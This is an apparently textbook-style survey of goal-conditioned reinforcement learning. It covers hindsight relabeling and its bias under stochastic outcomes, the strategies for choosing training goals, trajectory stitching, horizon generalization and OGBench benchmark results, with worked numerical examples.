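HER and GCSL relabel an attempt with a state that it reached. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, start from a more general question: for which task would this attempt have been a good one? Inferring an agent's objective from its behavior is known as inverse reinforcement learning. The answer might seem to be the task on which the attempt earned the most reward, but an easy task with generous rewards would then absorb nearly all the data. Their rule corrects for this:

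q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp[ R(τ, ψ) − log Z(ψ) ]

Here q(ψ | τ) is the probability of relabeling attempt τ with task ψ, p(ψ) is how common the task is, and R(τ, ψ) is the total reward the attempt would earn on it. The term log Z(ψ) is the best expected score any policy could achieve on that task, including a bonus for varied actions. Suppose two equally common tasks have best scores of 10 and 5.

| | Reward on task 1 (best score 10) | Reward on task 2 (best score 5) |
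|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 10 | 2 |
| Second attempt | 9 | 5 |

Both attempts earn more on task 1. After the subtraction, the first attempt scores 0 on task 1 and −3 on task 2, so it goes to task 1 with a probability of about 95%. The second scores −1 on task 1 and 0 on task 2, so it goes to task 2 with a probability of about 73%.

Relabeling with the final state is a special case in which the reward is minus infinity whenever the attempt ends anywhere but at the goal. The formula then gives all the probability to the final state. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this reward is rarely the one researchers care about.

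The general rule can also relabel an attempt with useful goals that it never reached. In one small grid world, the recorded data contained two routes that cross. Final-state relabeling pairs the start of each route only with that route's own end. The general rule also pairs the start of the first route with the end of the second, since the agent could change routes at the crossing. Q-learning reached every goal when trained on data relabeled this way, but only the goals in the top row with final-state relabeling.

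On six simulated goal-reaching tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues found that their method learned at least as fast as final, future and random relabeling. Random relabeling was competitive once they had tuned the number of training updates, and it beat final-state relabeling on some tasks, so the ranking in the HER experiments may not hold on other tasks. When they made the rewards extremely sparse on two of the tasks, only their method learned anything. It also works when there is no "achieved goal", for example when each task weights a walking robot's height, speed and effort differently. Its drawback is that the agent must evaluate every transition in a training batch against every task in the batch.

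### How relabeling hides failure

Relabeling removes failures from the record, and failures contain the information about risk. Suppose that, in a one-step episode, action A reaches g with probability 0.6 and action B reaches it with probability 0.2. Otherwise the robot lands in a ditch. During data collection the agent chooses each action half the time, which in 100 episodes gives, on average:

| | Action A | Action B |
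|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 50 |
| Ended at g | 30 | 10 |
| Ended in the ditch | 20 | 40 |
| Records relabeled with goal g | 30 | 10 |
| Successes among those records | 30 | 10 |

If the agent relabels every attempt with its final state as the goal, the 60 failures become successes at reaching the ditch, and the only records left with goal g are the 40 attempts that reached it. Value learning on these 40 records gives both actions a value of 1, as if each were certain to reach g, so the agent has no reason to prefer A.

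Imitation does somewhat better. Because A appears in three-quarters of the records for g, the agent picks A 75% of the time and reaches g with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 50%. Always choosing A would give 60%.

Further rounds of collecting data and imitating it may not close the gap. Suppose half the episodes aim for g and half for the ditch, and the agent trains each time on fresh data only. When the goal is g, the agent's rate of choosing A levels off at 90%, and it reaches g 56% of the time. When the goal is the ditch, it ends up choosing A 60% of the time, although B lands there twice as often as A. This happens because attempts at g fill the data with A, and the imitating policy isn't given the original goal of each attempt.

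HER keeps some records with their original goals, including failures, so its error is smaller. If every episode in the table aimed for g, and the buffer holds one original and four relabeled copies of each transition, the estimated values for g are 150/170, or 0.88, for A and 50/90, or 0.56, for B. The order is right, but both values are too high. If a slower route reaches g for certain in three steps, its value at γ = 0.9 is 0.81, and the agent would still choose A, whose true value is 0.6.

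Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the size of this distortion. Leaving out some of their conditions, it is an application of Bayes' rule:

p(s′ | s, a, g) = p(s′ | s, a) × p(g | s′) / p(g | s, a)

The left side is how often action a appears to lead to s′ among records relabeled with g. On the right, p(g | s′) is the chance that relabeling picks g once the agent has reached s′, and p(g | s, a) is the same chance before the action's result is known. For action A, the apparent probability of landing at g is 0.6 × 1/0.6 = 1, and the apparent probability of landing in the ditch is 0.4 × 0/0.6 = 0.

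Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trace the bias to choosing the goal based on how the action turned out. Practicing some goals more than others, or training on states the agent rarely visits, does not cause it. In their grid world, random gusts can push the agent off a cliff, and an agent trained with HER takes a short path along the edge even though a longer one would be better.

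The error can be extreme. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) gives the agent an extra action that moves it to a random state and freezes it there. This action is almost useless for reaching any particular goal, but HER records it as a perfect way of reaching wherever the agent lands. In the paper's experiments, the agent learned to choose it every time.

The bias disappears when each action has exactly one possible result. Knowing where the agent ended up then adds no information about the next state, so the two probabilities in the fraction are equal. Blier and Ollivier prove that HER is an unbiased form of Q-learning in any deterministic environment where every goal can be reached from every state. This helps explain HER's success with simulated robot arms, whose physics is deterministic. The proof doesn't cover a robot on a slippery floor, where the same action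 can have different results.

### Corrections

The simplest corrections change the weight given to relabeled records. *ARCHER* (2018), as Schramm and colleagues describe it, multiplies the training errors on relabeled and original records by different constants. Constant weights cannot remove the bias in the one-step example, because any positive weight on relabeled records keeps A's estimate above 0.6. Schramm and colleagues also reject a later method, Bias-Corrected HER, because its derivation assumes that the relabeled goal is independent of the next state.

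Blier and Ollivier avoid the dependence with an algorithm called δ-DQN. For each transition, it raises the value estimate for the goal the agent has just achieved. It then draws a second goal independently of what happened and uses it to pass values backward. The updates are unbiased but noisy. δ-DQN learned in the environment with the freezing action, where HER failed, and it learned to move a simulated gripper to a point. It failed to learn to push a box, which HER learned to do.

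Another approach keeps the relabeled records but estimates how often an action leads to a goal, instead of how often the records labeled with that goal were successes. Of the 50 attempts with A, 30 ended at g, which gives the correct probability of 0.6. Schroecker and Isbell fit a probability model to the goals that the agent reaches at random later times. The probability the model gives to a goal is proportional to the value when the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. They combine the model with ordinary Q-learning and use the larger of the two estimates, since each tends to be too low.

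Contrastive RL, the sorting method described earlier, avoids the bias in the same way. The goal g makes up 40% of its random comparison states, so the ratios behind its scores are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for A and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for B, and the agent picks A.

Schramm and colleagues keep HER's goal sampling and reweight the results. Suppose the agent has 100 records of action A with goal g. In half of them, g came from relabeling, and all 50 are successes. In the other half, g was chosen independently of the outcome, and there are 30 successes and 20 failures. Their formula gives each success a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of 2. The weighted totals are 60 and 40, which gives A the correct value of 0.6. The method needs the independently chosen goals because reweighting cannot recover failures that are missing from the data.

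To make this work over many steps, the USHER method gives the value function two goals, one that the policy is pursuing and one that determines the reward. Relabeling changes only the second. An extra output of the network estimates the probabilities needed to compute the weights.

Schramm and colleagues tested USHER where luck matters:

| Test | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing a ball, with a 50% chance of wind (simulation) | 55% | 75% |
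| Driving to a goal when a shortcut may be blocked (simulation) | about 50% | nearly 100% |
| The same on a physical robot | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

When the shortcut was blocked, the robot trained with HER repeatedly drove into the obstacle, while the robot trained with USHER hit it once and went around. This physical test is too small to show much by itself. In a simulated traffic problem, the car trained with HER ran the red light. USHER matched HER on three deterministic robot-arm tasks, so the correction did not slow learning where HER was already sound.

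USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. Its guarantee assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, but the throwing robot could not observe the wind. USHER performed best when Schramm and colleagues limited the weights to between about 0.77 and 1.3, which makes training steadier but removes part of the correction.

Newer methods still have trouble with random outcomes. Contrastive RL's estimates are too optimistic when an episode can end in a fall, and some quasimetric methods, including one from 2026, assume that each action has one fixed result.

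## How the choice of training goals shapes what is learned

Hindsight relabeling changes which goals an agent practices. Suppose the corridor robot starts every episode in cell 1 with a dock in cell 8, 9 or 10, and early on never gets past cell 4. Relabeling replaces most of the docks with cells the robot visited, so the robot mainly practices reaching cells 1 to 4. In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) distinguish three distributions of goals, which they call behavioral, achieved and desired.

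| Distribution | What it contains | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned (behavioral) goals | Goals the agent pursues while it collects data | Cells 8 to 10 |
| Achieved goals | Goals that the visited states satisfy | Cells 1 to 4 |
| Test (desired) goals | Goals the finished agent has to reach | Cells 8 to 10 |

In HER, the assigned goals come from the test distribution, but the data the agent learns from mixes assigned and achieved goals. At the settings that worked best, the large majority were achieved goals.

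Pitis and colleagues argue that, since an off-policy learner can relabel its past experience with different goals, the assigned goals matter only because they influence where the agent goes. Every successful trajectory must achieve its goal, so the agent should have more useful data about goals it has achieved more often. A neural network can generalize to some goals the agent has never achieved, as in the bit-flipping problem, but this has limits. When Pitis and colleagues trained agents with HER to lift a box to various heights, learning failed as the target heights increased.

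### Most relabeled goals are nearby

The future strategy, which did best in the HER experiments, mostly selects goals that are close in time. In a 50-step episode, a randomly chosen transition has about 25 steps left on average. The relabeled goal is a random state from those steps, so it is about 12.5 steps ahead on average. About half of the relabeled goals are within 10 steps, and only about 2% are more than 40 steps ahead. These figures count the steps the agent took, and a better policy would often need fewer to reach the same goals.

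Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev (2020), in *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a trade-off between reachability and coverage. Goals from later in the same episode are certainly reachable but cover a narrow range. Random goals cover a wider range, but many may be unreachable from the current state, which can lead Q-learning to bootstrap from incorrect values.

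If the possible goals form a known, finite list, the agent can update its values for all of them after every step instead of choosing one, as Kaelbling's algorithm did. Pardo and colleagues made this computationally practical with a network that takes only the observation as input and outputs a value for every action and every goal at once. They trained it on 2,317 random mazes and tested it on 10 new ones. After a million updates, the network gave the correct first action for 99% of state-goal pairs. A conventional network with the goal as an input did worse, learning values that decreased with distance from the agent without accounting for the walls.

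The choice of goals explains only part of such gains. On Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the new network also beat a network that took the goal as input and trained on all goals, so the new network's design helped too.

### Training on many goals to reach one

In the robot-arm experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, HER learned faster when the goals varied than when every episode had the same goal, even though the agent was then tested on a wider range of goals. They advise training on several goals even if the user cares about only one.

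Their pick-and-place task shows why the mix of goals matters. The targets were 10 to 45 cm up, and at first the agent could learn the task only if some episodes began with the box in the gripper. The researchers later found that it could learn without this help if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air, though they report this only in a footnote, without data. A likely explanation is that an agent that has never lifted the box achieves only goals on the table, so it learns nothing directly about reaching targets in the air from relabeling. Targets on the table give it goals it can reach by pushing. As it handles the box more, it will sometimes lift it, and relabeling can then use positions in the air as goals.

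### Goals of intermediate difficulty

An algorithm can pick the goals, so no one has to mix easy and hard ones by hand. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Held, Florensa and colleagues (2017) assign goals that the current policy reaches between a third and two-thirds of the time. They estimate the success rate from three attempts, so a goal qualifies if one or two succeed. Harder goals produce too little reward to learn from, and the agent has already largely mastered the easier ones. Their learner is on-policy and does no relabeling, so the assigned goals are also the training goals.

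The training goals come from a pair of neural networks. One network generates candidate goals, and the other learns to distinguish them from goals of suitable difficulty that the agent has already tried. The first network is trained to generate candidates that the second classifies as suitable. It starts by imitating the states that the untrained policy visits, because otherwise there might be no suitable goals to learn from. Half of the assigned goals are reused from earlier in training, because the agent tended to forget how to reach goals it had stopped practicing.

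In a U-shaped maze, the proposed goals moved around the bend as the agent improved, and the agent learned much faster than one trained on uniformly random goals. Only about 20% of the proposed goals were of the intended difficulty at any time, so the method apparently tolerates a lot of imprecision. But the comparison favored the method, because the random goals came from a 10 m square around a 6 m maze, which made at least 64% of them impossible. Some of the gain must come from avoiding impossible goals.

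### Goals the agent has rarely reached

Measuring a goal's difficulty requires repeated attempts at it. Two other methods instead choose goals based on how often the agent has visited each state, which it can estimate from data it already has. The table shows how they would assign goals if 60% of the corridor robot's episodes had ended in cell 1, 30% in cell 2 and 10% in cell 3.

| Goal | Share of the record | Skew-Fit, α = −0.5 | Skew-Fit, α = −1 | MEGA |
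|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 60% | 47% | 33% | 0% |
| Cell 2 | 30% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Cell 3 | 10% | 19% | 33% | 100% |

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019) introduced Skew-Fit, which weights each recorded state by its estimated probability raised to the power α, where α lies between −1 and 0. Rare states get more weight, so the robot attempts cell 3 more often than it would if it sampled goals directly from its record. Sometimes it overshoots into cell 4, which becomes the new rare cell. Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to a uniform distribution over all valid states, even when those states are not known in advance. A uniform distribution also minimizes the worst-case mismatch with unknown test goals. The proof assumes that the states the agent reaches are at least as varied as the goals it pursues, which would not hold for a policy that ignored its goals and stood still.

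Skew-Fit matters most when goals are images, because almost all random arrays of pixels show nothing real. When Pong and colleagues sampled goals from a model of past images without reweighting, the goals collapsed toward the starting state, and in a door-opening task the goal images always showed a closed door. With Skew-Fit, a physical robot began to open a door occasionally after three hours and succeeded 95% of the time by the end of training, without any reward written for the task. Without Skew-Fit, the same learner began to open the door only after five hours. Skew-Fit was also the only method to make significant progress with a simulated four-legged robot in a labyrinth. The other methods, including that of Held and colleagues, mostly set goals near the start.

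Maximum entropy goal achievement (MEGA), from Pitis and colleagues, goes further and picks past achievements in the least explored areas. The agent goes back to the edge of what it has reached and explores from there. This moves the edge outward in every direction, which is useful when nobody knows where the test goals lie relative to the start. If the test goals are known, a variant called OMEGA gradually switches to them:

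share of episodes with a test goal = 1 / max(D − 3, 1)

Here D measures how poorly the achieved goals cover the test goals. D is infinite while some test goals are entirely missing from the record of achieved goals, so none of the goals the agent pursues are test goals. At D = 8, 20% of them are, and once D falls to 4 the agent pursues only test goals. Pitis and colleagues report that on long mazes and block stacking, their approach needed less than a tenth of the data that the best earlier methods used.

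### Goals from a demonstration

Expanding in every direction is wasteful when expert demonstrations can guide the agent. Cago, the method in Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, picks goals along these demonstrations. It counts how often the agent has come close to each state in a demonstration and finds the furthest state with enough visits, for example 100. It then picks a random goal from the states around that point, within 10% of the demonstration's length. If the furthest such state in a 200-step demonstration is at step 120, the goal comes from steps 100 to 140. After the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time, a second policy, trained to imitate the expert, takes over and explores further.

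With 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, Cago beat the other methods on difficult simulated tasks for robot arms and hands, and it was the only one with high success rates on the three hardest. But it must start each training episode from the initial state of a demonstration. Its visit counts are also an imperfect measure of skill, because they do not fall when the agent forgets how to reach a state.

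Duan and colleagues also tested a version that always pursued the final state of the demonstration, but it did much worse on the three tasks they tried. They explain that the agent often wandered far from the demonstrated route, where the imitating policy could make little progress.

### A single hard goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, report the opposite result for contrastive RL, which learns to tell real future states from random ones. Their agent pursued one difficult goal in every training episode, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. The tasks were putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins and inserting a peg, all with a robot arm, and navigating a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. The single-goal agent first succeeded after about 3,200 attempts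 with the lid and 15,900 with the peg, averaged over five runs. It clearly outperformed the same algorithm trained on a human-designed range of easy, medium and hard goals.

Before its first success, the agent learned to move its hand, then to push the object and then to pick it up. Liu and colleagues could not explain why. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, trace the behavior to the embeddings in the two-stream network:

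1. At the start, all states have nearly the same embedding, so every state looks like the goal.
2. Training teaches the network to tell visited states apart. Whatever their embeddings have in common with the goal's doesn't help with this, so it shrinks, and visited states come to look less like the goal.
3. The policy seeks states that look like the goal, which are now the unvisited ones.
4. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal appears among the real futures of the states on the way. Those states come to resemble it, and the agent repeats the route.

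The proof of the second step assumes that the goal's own embedding stays fixed, but experiments support the account. Giving a patch of one room the goal's embedding often made the agent detour there, even on trips that ended at the real goal. The same exploration appeared when the embeddings were stored in a table instead of computed by a neural network. When a table of separate similarity scores for each pair of states replaced the embeddings, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. In a maze with four rooms, assigning uniformly random goals prevented effective exploration, because the states the agent visited often continued to look like the goal.

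These findings are compatible with the benefits of varied goals. Liu and colleagues assign the agent a single hard goal, but they still train the value function on the states the agent reaches and the policy on many different goals. Performance fell when they trained the policy only on the hard goal. This agrees with the advice from the HER experiments if that advice is about the goals used for training.

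The studies disagree about which goals to assign because their learners differ in how they reach new states. In contrastive RL, the embeddings draw the agent toward unvisited states while it pursues a distant goal. Most other learners have no such mechanism. When Liu and colleagues assigned only the hard goal, a standard algorithm with HER rarely reached it, and contrastive RL with a concatenated network was also ineffective. For these learners, exploration has to come from varied or carefully chosen goals. The failure of Cago's final-goal version fits this explanation, since its learner is not contrastive and its exploring policy works only near the demonstrations.

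Even contrastive RL does not explore everywhere. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent an impossible goal in a maze, it headed toward the goal, got stuck and left many states unvisited.

The experiments also tested different abilities. Liu and colleagues measured success at the one goal they assigned, while Pong and colleagues tested their image-based agents on goals from across the whole range of valid states. An agent can do well on the first test without being able to reach most other goals. Bastankhah and colleagues report that single-goal contrastive RL can reach a range of goals after a simple change to how it selects actions. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with Skew-Fit or MEGA. A fairer comparison would give every method the same learner and amount of data, then measure success across the whole goal space.

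## New pairings of states and goals, and longer distances

A goal can be new to an agent in several ways, and some are much harder than others. The table gives an example of each for the corridor robot.

| How the goal is new | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Between training goals | Docks in cells 4 and 6 | A dock in cell 5 |
| New pairing of state and goal | Trips within cells 1 to 6, and trips within cells 5 to 10 | From cell 4 to a dock in cell 7 |
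| Longer distance | Trips of up to 3 steps, all along the corridor | From cell 1 to a dock in cell 10 |
| Outside the training range | Trips within cells 1 to 8 | A dock in cell 10 |
| New kind of goal | Reach a cell | Visit cell 3, then cell 8 |

The robot has often left cell 4 and often arrived in cell 7, but never on the same trip, so the short trip from cell 4 to cell 7 is a new pairing. A trip longer than any in training is also always a new pairing. Schaul and colleagues held out a random half of the goals, and these mostly lay between training goals, which is the easiest case of generalization.

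Even if a state and goal were never paired in training, or are farther apart than any pair that was, the training data can contain every part of the route between them. Success then depends on whether the learning method can combine those parts.

### Two trips that cross

Suppose one recorded trip goes from room A through a crossing, X, to room B. Another goes from room C through X to room D, and a third goes from A into a closet. Moving between neighboring places takes one step. The robot is now in A and has to get to D, but no recorded trip goes from A to D.

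| Recorded step | Goals that imitation pairs with it | Value of the step for goal D |
|---|---|---|
| A to X | X, B | 0.9 |
| A to the closet | The closet | 0 |
| C to X | X, D | 0.9 |
| X to B | B | 0 |
| X to D | D | 1 |

Imitation methods such as GCSL label each action with goals taken from later in the same trip. No action from A is labeled with D as its goal, so imitation doesn't teach the robot to choose the crossing over the closet.

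Value learning fills in the last column with the Bellman equation. The step from X to D reaches the goal, so its value is 1. The step from A to X earns no reward, but the best action at X has a value of 1, so the step has a value of 0.9. No recorded trip leaves the closet or room B, so steps into them have a value of 0. The robot therefore heads for X and then D. Researchers call this stitching: reaching a goal by joining parts of different recorded trajectories, none of which covers the whole route.

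The "future" strategy, which worked best in the HER experiments, never pairs the step from A to X with goal D, because D does not come later in that trip. Drawing goals at random from the whole record produces that pairing, although it did worst in those experiments.

### Imitation does not stitch

In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) explain why more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each recorded trip comes from one of several policies, and a single blended policy acts as they do on average in each state. At the crossing, the blended policy turns toward B or D regardless of where it came from. It visits every place as often as the original policies do, but it sometimes travels from A to D. None of the original policies ever does, so even an unlimited number of recorded trips would not include that pairing.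 Ghugare and colleagues measure stitching as the gap between an agent's success on pairings from the blended policy and on pairings from the original ones.

They also found that a popular set of maze datasets used to test stitching already contained most of the test pairings, so good scores didn't show that a method could stitch. Their replacement used the same mazes, with a point mass or a four-legged ant robot, but each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region. The test trips went from one region to another.

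Two imitation methods performed poorly on these trips. One used an ordinary network, and the other, the Decision Transformer, also took recent states and actions as input. In the point-mass mazes, ten times as much data barely helped the Decision Transformer, and extra layers had no effect.

Ghugare and colleagues fixed much of the problem by relabeling across trips. Their method finds a state close to a training example's goal, from any trip, and replaces the goal with a later state from that trip. In the building, the step from A to X has X as one of its goals. The trip from C also passes through X and ends at D, so the step from A to X can now appear with goal D. This improved both imitation methods on five of the six mazes.

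The method's weakness is that it needs to know which states are close together. Ghugare and colleagues used the straight-line distance between state vectors, under which two points on either side of a thin wall could count as neighbors. The method still helped on most of their image-based tasks, where they had expected this simple measure to be less reliable.

### Stitching without bootstrapping

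Stitching is usually harder than the crossing at X suggests. A robot with many joints almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its trajectories rarely cross. Bootstrapping can then carry value from one trajectory to another only if the network gives similar states similar values. If it does, a method without bootstrapping might also be able to stitch trajectories.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* Their agents pick up boxes in a small grid world and put them down on targets. They compared bootstrapped methods, including a deep Q-network with relabeled goals, half of which were random, with methods that learn from the outcomes of complete trajectories, including contrastive RL.

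In one test, the agents trained on moving boxes between adjacent quarters of a 6 × 6 board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, the deep Q-network succeeded almost every time, while contrastive RL did much worse on the diagonal trips than on the ones it had practiced. The deep Q-network got worse with more boxes and never succeeded with four. Bortkiewicz and colleagues noticed that agents often carried a box straight to the final quarter while other boxes were still elsewhere. That arrangement never occurred in training, so the agents faced unfamiliar states as well as new pairings.

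A second test used only states familiar from training. The board had three boxes. In training one always started on a target, but at test time none did. The bootstrapped methods did almost as well as in training, and contrastive RL's performance dropped only a little. One method without bootstrapping did poorly, probably because it explored badly. A larger value network narrowed the gap between training and test more than switching to a bootstrapped method did.

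These results are compatible with the failures of imitation, because the agents in the box world learned values and collected 500 million transitions of their own, while the imitation methods copied actions from a fixed dataset. Together the two studies suggest that stitching doesn't require bootstrapping, and that bootstrapping doesn't guarantee stitching when there are enough objects. However, the box world is simple, with six actions, and the evidence from simulated robots is less favorable to contrastive RL.

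### From short trips to long ones

A corridor robot that has practiced only short trips could make a nine-step trip by joining several of them. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) study this ability in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A policy has horizon generalization if, when it is optimal for all pairs of states less than some distance apart, it is also optimal for all other pairs.

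They connect it to a property called planning invariance. A policy is planning-invariant if it takes the same action for a distant goal g as for a waypoint w on the way there:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

The waypoint comes from a planner that picks a state on a shortest route from s to g. The argument from planning invariance to horizon generalization works by repeated doubling:

1. Suppose the robot always takes the best action when the goal is up to two steps away.
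2. A goal four steps away has a waypoint two steps away. The robot takes the same action for both, so its action is also the best one for the distant goal.
3. After that step the goal is three steps away, and the same reasoning applies. The robot can therefore make every trip of up to four steps.
4. Repeating the argument covers trips of up to eight steps, then sixteen, which is more than the length of the corridor.

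Myers and colleagues prove that policies minimizing a quasimetric distance can have both properties, because the triangle inequality makes the distances to the goal and to the waypoint consistent. The proof requires the policy to be optimal for nearby goals from every state, so it doesn't cover a part of the corridor that the robot has never visited. Planning invariance also isn't enough by itself. A policy that moves at random chooses actions the same way for the goal and the waypoint, but it isn't good at reaching either.

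Real networks make errors, and each doubling of the distance adds more. Myers and colleagues summarize this with η, the share of its success rate that a policy keeps when the distance doubles. If a policy always succeeds at the training distance, then at eight times that distance it succeeds 51% of the time with η = 0.8, and 12.5% of the time with η = 0.5. They also add up the success rate over all distances, in units of the training distance, and call the total the policy's reach. It is 1.125 for η = 0.1 and infinite when η is at least 0.5. A policy with infinite reach can still have a success rate that falls toward zero as the distance grows, as happens at η = 0.5.

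In a simple navigation task, contrastive RL had an η of about 0.8 with a quasimetric network and about 0.5 with the ordinary distance between embeddings. A version with an unconstrained network did worse. Methods that benefited less from an added planner tended to keep more of their success at long distances, as the theory predicts.

Myers and colleagues then trained the ant robot on goals at most 10 meters away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods generalized much further than others, but none generalized perfectly. In a winding ant maze and with a simulated humanoid, the quasimetric network again kept more of its success than the standard one.

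In the box world, however, replacing contrastive RL's ordinary distance with a quasimetric one slowed learning and lowered the success rate. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest this is because trips there take equally long in both directions, so a network that allows for asymmetry is more complicated than it needs to be.

### Deeper networks

Contrastive RL can also cover longer distances with deeper networks. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained the ant robot in a U-shaped maze on starts and goals at most 3 units apart. They then tested it on three goals on the other side of the wall. The full route around the U spans 6 units.

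| Layers in each network | Result on the longer trips |
|---|---|
| 4 | Reached only the easiest goal, 4 units from the start |
| 16 | Moderate success |
| 64 | Did much better, and sometimes reached the hardest goal |

Results from a related maze suggest why depth helps. The four-layer network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer network's values followed the route around the wall. The difference matters little for a nearby goal in open space, but a robot that heads straight for the goal in a U-shaped maze gets stuck.

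Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that depth couldn't make up for poor data. They trained a deep network and a shallow one on the same experience, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow and explored little. In their tests on prerecorded data, four-layer networks often had the highest success rate. The networks of about 1,000 layers in the paper's title were for a humanoid maze, so the evidence on longer distances stops at 64 layers.

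### Success and maze size

The fixed data in those tests came from *OGBench*, a benchmark by Park, Frans and colleagues (2024). Its 85 datasets cover simulated robots that move through mazes or handle objects, and a drawing task in which an agent recreates pictures on a grid. Each goal is a complete state, and each task has five fixed pairs of start and goal. The score is the average success rate over the five pairs.

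The mazes come in medium, large and giant sizes. The giant maze is twice the size of the large one, and the ant needs about 1,000 steps for its longest route. In the standard data, a noisy expert travels throughout the maze to one random goal after another. The stitching data has only trips of at most four maze cells, and the agent may need to join up to eight of them. The scores below are for the ant.

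| Method | Standard: medium | Standard: large | Standard: giant | Short trips: medium | Short trips: large | Short trips: giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (GCBC) | 29 | 24 | 0 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped state values (GCIVL) | 72 | 16 | 0 | 44 | 18 | 0 |
| Quasimetric RL | 88 | 75 | 14 | 59 | 18 | 0 |
| Contrastive RL | 95 | 83 | 16 | 53 | 11 | 0 |
| Subgoals (HIQL) | 96 | 91 | 65 | 94 | 67 | 2 |

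GCIVL is a standard method that learns V(s, g) by bootstrapping and then trains a policy from it. When Park, Mann and Levine reran it on the standard data, it scored 71 on the medium maze, 16 on the large maze and 0 on the giant maze. Their own goal representation, which describes each goal by its distances from other states, raised the medium and large scores to 75 and 28 but left the giant maze at 0.

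These scores fall mostly because the goals are farther away. Each agent is tested in the maze where it trained, and the standard data covers the whole maze, so no place is unfamiliar. A larger maze also has many more pairs of places to learn about, which may account for some of the decline.

The ant has to keep walking for hundreds of steps as well as find the route, and this is part of the difficulty. When the robot is a point mass with no legs to control, quasimetric RL scores 82, 86 and 68 on the three maze sizes with standard data, and 80, 84 and 50 with data from short trips, so it can evidently learn long routes. With the ant in the giant maze, it scores 14 with standard data and 0 with short trips.

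Park, Frans and colleagues conclude that methods that estimate the best possible values stitch better than contrastive RL, which estimates the values of the recorded behavior. The point mass results support this, because contrastive RL scored 0 in all three mazes when trained on short trips. The ant results are less clear, because with short trips in the medium maze, contrastive RL outscored GCIVL, which estimates the best possible values.

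Some OGBench scores don't measure how well an agent handles different goals. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses versions of the tasks with one fixed goal and training data that already includes rewards computed for that goal. A high score on these versions shows that a method can learn a long task with a single goal.

### Planning over subgoals

The clearest improvement on long routes comes from splitting them up. Hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL), the subgoal method in the table, uses one policy to pick a subgoal partway along the route and another to pick the actions that lead to it. Both are learned from a single value function of the same type as GCIVL's, so the rise from 16 to 91 in the large maze probably comes from how the policies use the values.

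Some arithmetic shows why this could matter. Suppose γ is 0.99, the goal is 500 steps away and the network's values are typically off by 0.001. A step forward leaves the robot 499 steps from the goal, and a step back leaves it 501 steps away. The values of those two states differ by about 0.0001, which is smaller than the network's typical error. Two possible subgoals, one 25 steps closer to the goal and one 25 steps farther away, differ in value by about 0.003, which is large enough to detect. Once the robot has a subgoal 25 steps away, the values after a step forward and a step back differ by about 0.016.

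A perfectly planning-invariant policy, in Myers and colleagues' terms, would gain nothing from subgoals, so the large gap between HIQL and GCIVL suggests that GCIVL's policy is far from planning-invariant.

Subgoals help less when the recorded trips are very short. In the giant maze with short trips, HIQL scored only 2 with the ant. HIQL also loses much of its advantage when outcomes are partly random. One maze is as big as the large one but contains teleporters, which sometimes send the robot to a dead end. With standard data, HIQL scored 91 in the large maze but 42 in the teleporter maze, where contrastive RL scored 53. Park, Frans and colleagues attribute this to value functions learned as if lucky outcomes were repeatable, the same error that hindsight relabeling can cause.

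The results are also mixed when a robot arm has to move several objects in sequence. In the recorded data, the arm moves one random cube at a time, while the test goals require it to move, stack or swap cubes.

| Cubes | GCIVL, direct access to the state | HIQL, direct access to the state | GCIVL, camera images | HIQL, camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 15 | 60 | 89 |
| 2 | 36 | 6 | 10 | 39 |
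| 3 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

With one or two cubes, subgoals hurt performance when the agent had direct access to the state and helped when it had camera images. Neither method did well with three or four cubes.

A policy that receives only the next subgoal may reach it in a state that makes the following one difficult, because it has no information about what comes after. In one experiment by Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, a humanoid with a shallow network learned to throw itself toward its target. That can work for a final goal, but at a waypoint it would leave the robot on the floor with most of the route left. Specifying the whole body's state in each subgoal would prevent this but make each subgoal harder to reach.

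## Goals outside the training range

Suppose the corridor robot has trained only on trips within cells 1 to 8, and the dock then moves to cell 10. All the training goals lie on one side of the new dock, so the robot has to extrapolate. Researchers call such a goal out-of-distribution (OOD).

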